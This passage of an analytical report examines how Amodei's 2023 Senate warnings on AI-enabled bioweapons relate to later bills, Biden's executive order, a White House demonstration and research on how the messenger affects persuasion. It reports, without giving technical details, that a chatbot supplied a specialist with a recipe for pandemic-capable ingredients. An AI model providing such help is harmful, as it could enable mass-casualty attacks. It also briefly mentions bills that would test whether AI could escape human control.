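The announcement from Senator Markey's office, *Sens Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), cited "increasing warnings" that AI could help people make such weapons, but did not name Anthropic. The Johns Hopkins center and three other organisations, including the Federation of American Scientists, supported the first bill. Amodei's testimony cannot have caused either bill. His private briefings to officials might have reached one of the two senators earlier, but there is no evidence that they did. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), lists no action on the first bill after its introduction.

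Blumenthal and Hawley published a proposal on 7 September, six weeks after the hearing. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces the full text. The proposal would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body's staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, which Blumenthal had warned about in July.

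The framework does not mention biology, Amodei or the hearing. It names fake intimate images, child sexual abuse material and election interference as harms already emerging from AI, and its national security section is about keeping technology away from hostile countries. It also sets no qualifications for testers, although this was the one idea Blumenthal had taken from the biosecurity experts' work.

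The framework's compulsory testing would have covered biological dangers without naming them. Amodei had not asked for a law specific to biology, so the framework gave him much of what he wanted on testing, but it did not provide funding for the science of measurement, which he had also wanted. At a hearing the following week, Blumenthal called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

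Several people could claim some credit for its contents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new body to license AI software. Bengio had called for licensing in his Senate testimony in July. But Blumenthal had listed licensing and outside testing among his own ideas before the July witnesses spoke.

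President Biden's executive order of 30 October went much further on biology. One provision was very close to Amodei's subject and covered the kind of results Anthropic's experts had produced. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of any red teaming on whether a model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

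Other provisions probably had different origins. The order set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. It also required officials to develop a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Amodei had not asked the Senate for either provision, and the order does not mention his testimony. The Johns Hopkins specialists had publicly supported a bill on synthetic DNA in July, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023).

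Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions". Semafor described her speech, the order and Amodei's testimony as parts of one debate, but did not claim that any of them had caused another. In August 2024, CNAS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* that experts had begun warning about AI and biology soon after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and that the heads of AI companies and Harris had since taken up the warnings.

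President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI's future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Anyone who believes this would see a company's experts as part of its sales effort. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that a new frontier model later made the administration reconsider. If he is right, the model's abilities influenced officials more than the identity of the people warning them.

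The government had meanwhile lost many of the people best able to assess such warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Security Council's health security unit had also closed. A White House official said some staff at the council and several agencies were still working on biodefence, according to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

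Some senators went on to propose legislation. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an office to guard against the use of AI in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Before releasing an advanced system, developers would have to submit it for tests of whether people could use it as a weapon and whether it could escape human control. Developers who failed to comply would face penalties, MacKenzie wrote in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

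This is the closest Blumenthal and Hawley have come to what Amodei requested in 2023, but Hawley gave a broader reason for it. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) quotes him as saying that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labour protections "take a back seat to AI".

A House subcommittee eventually heard from a biosecurity specialist in person, which Blumenthal's subcommittee had not done in July 2023. Pannu (2025), a doctor and senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins center, gave the testimony in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* and did not represent an AI company. The whole hearing was about AI and biosecurity, and it took place almost two and a half years after Amodei had summarised his experts' findings for the Senate.

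### The box of test tubes

Casagrande had taken his concerns to the government himself before Amodei testified. Bloomberg Law reported that he entered the White House grounds with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had provided the recipe. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April 2023, three months before the hearing, and places it in a building next to the White House.

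In The New York Times's differing account, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help, put the unassembled pieces in test tubes and packed the box. A colleague, whom the newspaper did not name, then took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

In later accounts, an opinion piece in TIME credited Casagrande with obtaining the recipe, and Hiebert wrote in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* that Anthropic's Claude had recommended the ingredients.

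| Account | Who consulted the chatbot | Who took the box to officials | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Law | Casagrande | Casagrande | Not named |
| The New York Times | Esvelt | An unnamed colleague | ChatGPT |
| TIME | Casagrande | Casagrande | Not named |
| Hiebert | Not stated | Casagrande | Claude |

The simplest explanation is that Esvelt prepared the box and Casagrande presented it. The New York Times does not confirm that Casagrande was the colleague, but two people are unlikely to have taken such a box to the White House in the same year. If so, Bloomberg simplified the story when it said the chatbot gave Casagrande the recipe. The chatbot was probably ChatGPT, because The New York Times interviewed Esvelt and described his part in the work. Hiebert may have confused the demonstration with Gryphon's testing of Claude.

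The demonstration showed that a specialist could get accurate instructions from a chatbot and obtain the materials it listed. Hiebert wrote that the visit had "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction, but it did not establish that. A genetic engineer had asked the questions and could tell whether the answers were right, and nobody had assembled the ingredients. Nobody had tested whether he could have found the same information without a chatbot, either.

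It may nevertheless have persuaded officials more effectively than the testimony persuaded senators. According to Bloomberg's podcast description, it alarmed White House officials and "woke them up" to the danger. That is Bloomberg's wording, and the officials might have described their reaction more calmly. Still, they had seen a physical object and could question the specialist who brought it, while the senators heard two sentences about a study they could not see.

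The demonstration's influence is also hard to trace. Someone drafting the executive order that autumn could have heard about the box, attended one of Anthropic's private briefings, listened to RAND or read the Johns Hopkins proposals. These sources were not fully independent, so an official who heard the same warning three times might have heard it from one small group of people. Casagrande worked for Anthropic, and Esvelt has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, though The New York Times did not say when.

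Biosecurity specialists almost certainly influenced the order, since it includes measures they had supported and Amodei had not requested. There is much less evidence that Amodei's mention of them to the Senate made a difference.

### Experiments on who delivers a message

In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how a speaker's interests affect listeners. They attributed arguments for giving courts and prosecutors more or less power to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have helped him, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

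Amodei's warning also seemed to go against his own interest, but this would make it more credible only to people who think regulation hurts AI companies. Vance thought regulation might help large companies, so he was more suspicious of such warnings when they came from those companies.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two kinds of suspected bias. A speaker's background may give him a slanted view of the facts, or he may know the facts but tell his audience what it wants to hear. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment, along with information about his background or his audience. The speech was more persuasive when that information had led them to expect him to take the opposite position, such as when he was addressing supporters of business.

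The two kinds of bias had opposite effects on Amodei's credibility. People would expect the head of an AI company to play down AI's dangers, so his background made the warning more credible. But he was speaking to a chairman who already wanted regulation, so a suspicious listener could think he was saying what his audience wanted to hear. Citing biosecurity experts might have helped with the first bias, because their background differed from his. It could do little about the second, since Amodei chose what to tell the senators about their work.

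A later experiment, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012), bears more directly on company-funded research. The researchers sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and received 269 replies. They varied the quality of the trials and randomly named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the federal medical research agency), or no one as the funder.

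The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable answer in two conditions. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were 0.52 times as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one. If half the doctors would prescribe the drug after the government's trial, about 34% would do so after the company's. Disclosing company funding multiplied the odds by 0.68 compared with giving no information about funding.

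Quality mattered more than company funding, with odds 3.07 times as high for a high-quality trial as for a medium-quality one. The penalty for company funding was similar at every level of quality, so multiplying the two effects gives a rough combined estimate. A high-quality trial with disclosed company funding would have about twice the odds of a medium-quality trial that gave no source of funding (3.07 × 0.68 ≈ 2.1).

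If senators react as these doctors did, disclosing Gryphon's fee would have made Amodei somewhat less credible, but describing a strong study in detail could have more than made up for it. He did neither. The doctors also made the mistake of marking down good company-funded trials as well as bad ones. A senator who dismissed Gryphon's findings simply because Anthropic had paid for them could make the same mistake.

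None of these experiments involved legislators, and there are good reasons to expect legislators to respond differently. Doctors learn to read clinical trials, but few senators know how to judge a test of an AI model. The participants in the two psychology experiments read a short text by a stranger, whereas Blumenthal had talked to Amodei privately before the hearing. Participants also gave their opinions immediately, while a senator has to consider voters, donors and party leaders and then find enough votes to pass a bill, so even a warning that convinces every senator who hears it may not produce a law.

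The experiments also did not test exactly what Amodei did, which was to add unnamed specialists to his own warning. A researcher could test this by giving each person one of four versions of the same warning: from the company alone, from the company with unnamed specialists, from the company with named specialists whose fees it disclosed, or from independent specialists. Detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 60% between any two versions would take about 380 people per group, or roughly 1,500 in total, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Even if all 100 senators took part in a simpler experiment with two groups of 50, it would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 76%. Congressional aides would be more practical subjects, because there are thousands of them and they write many of the briefing notes that senators read.
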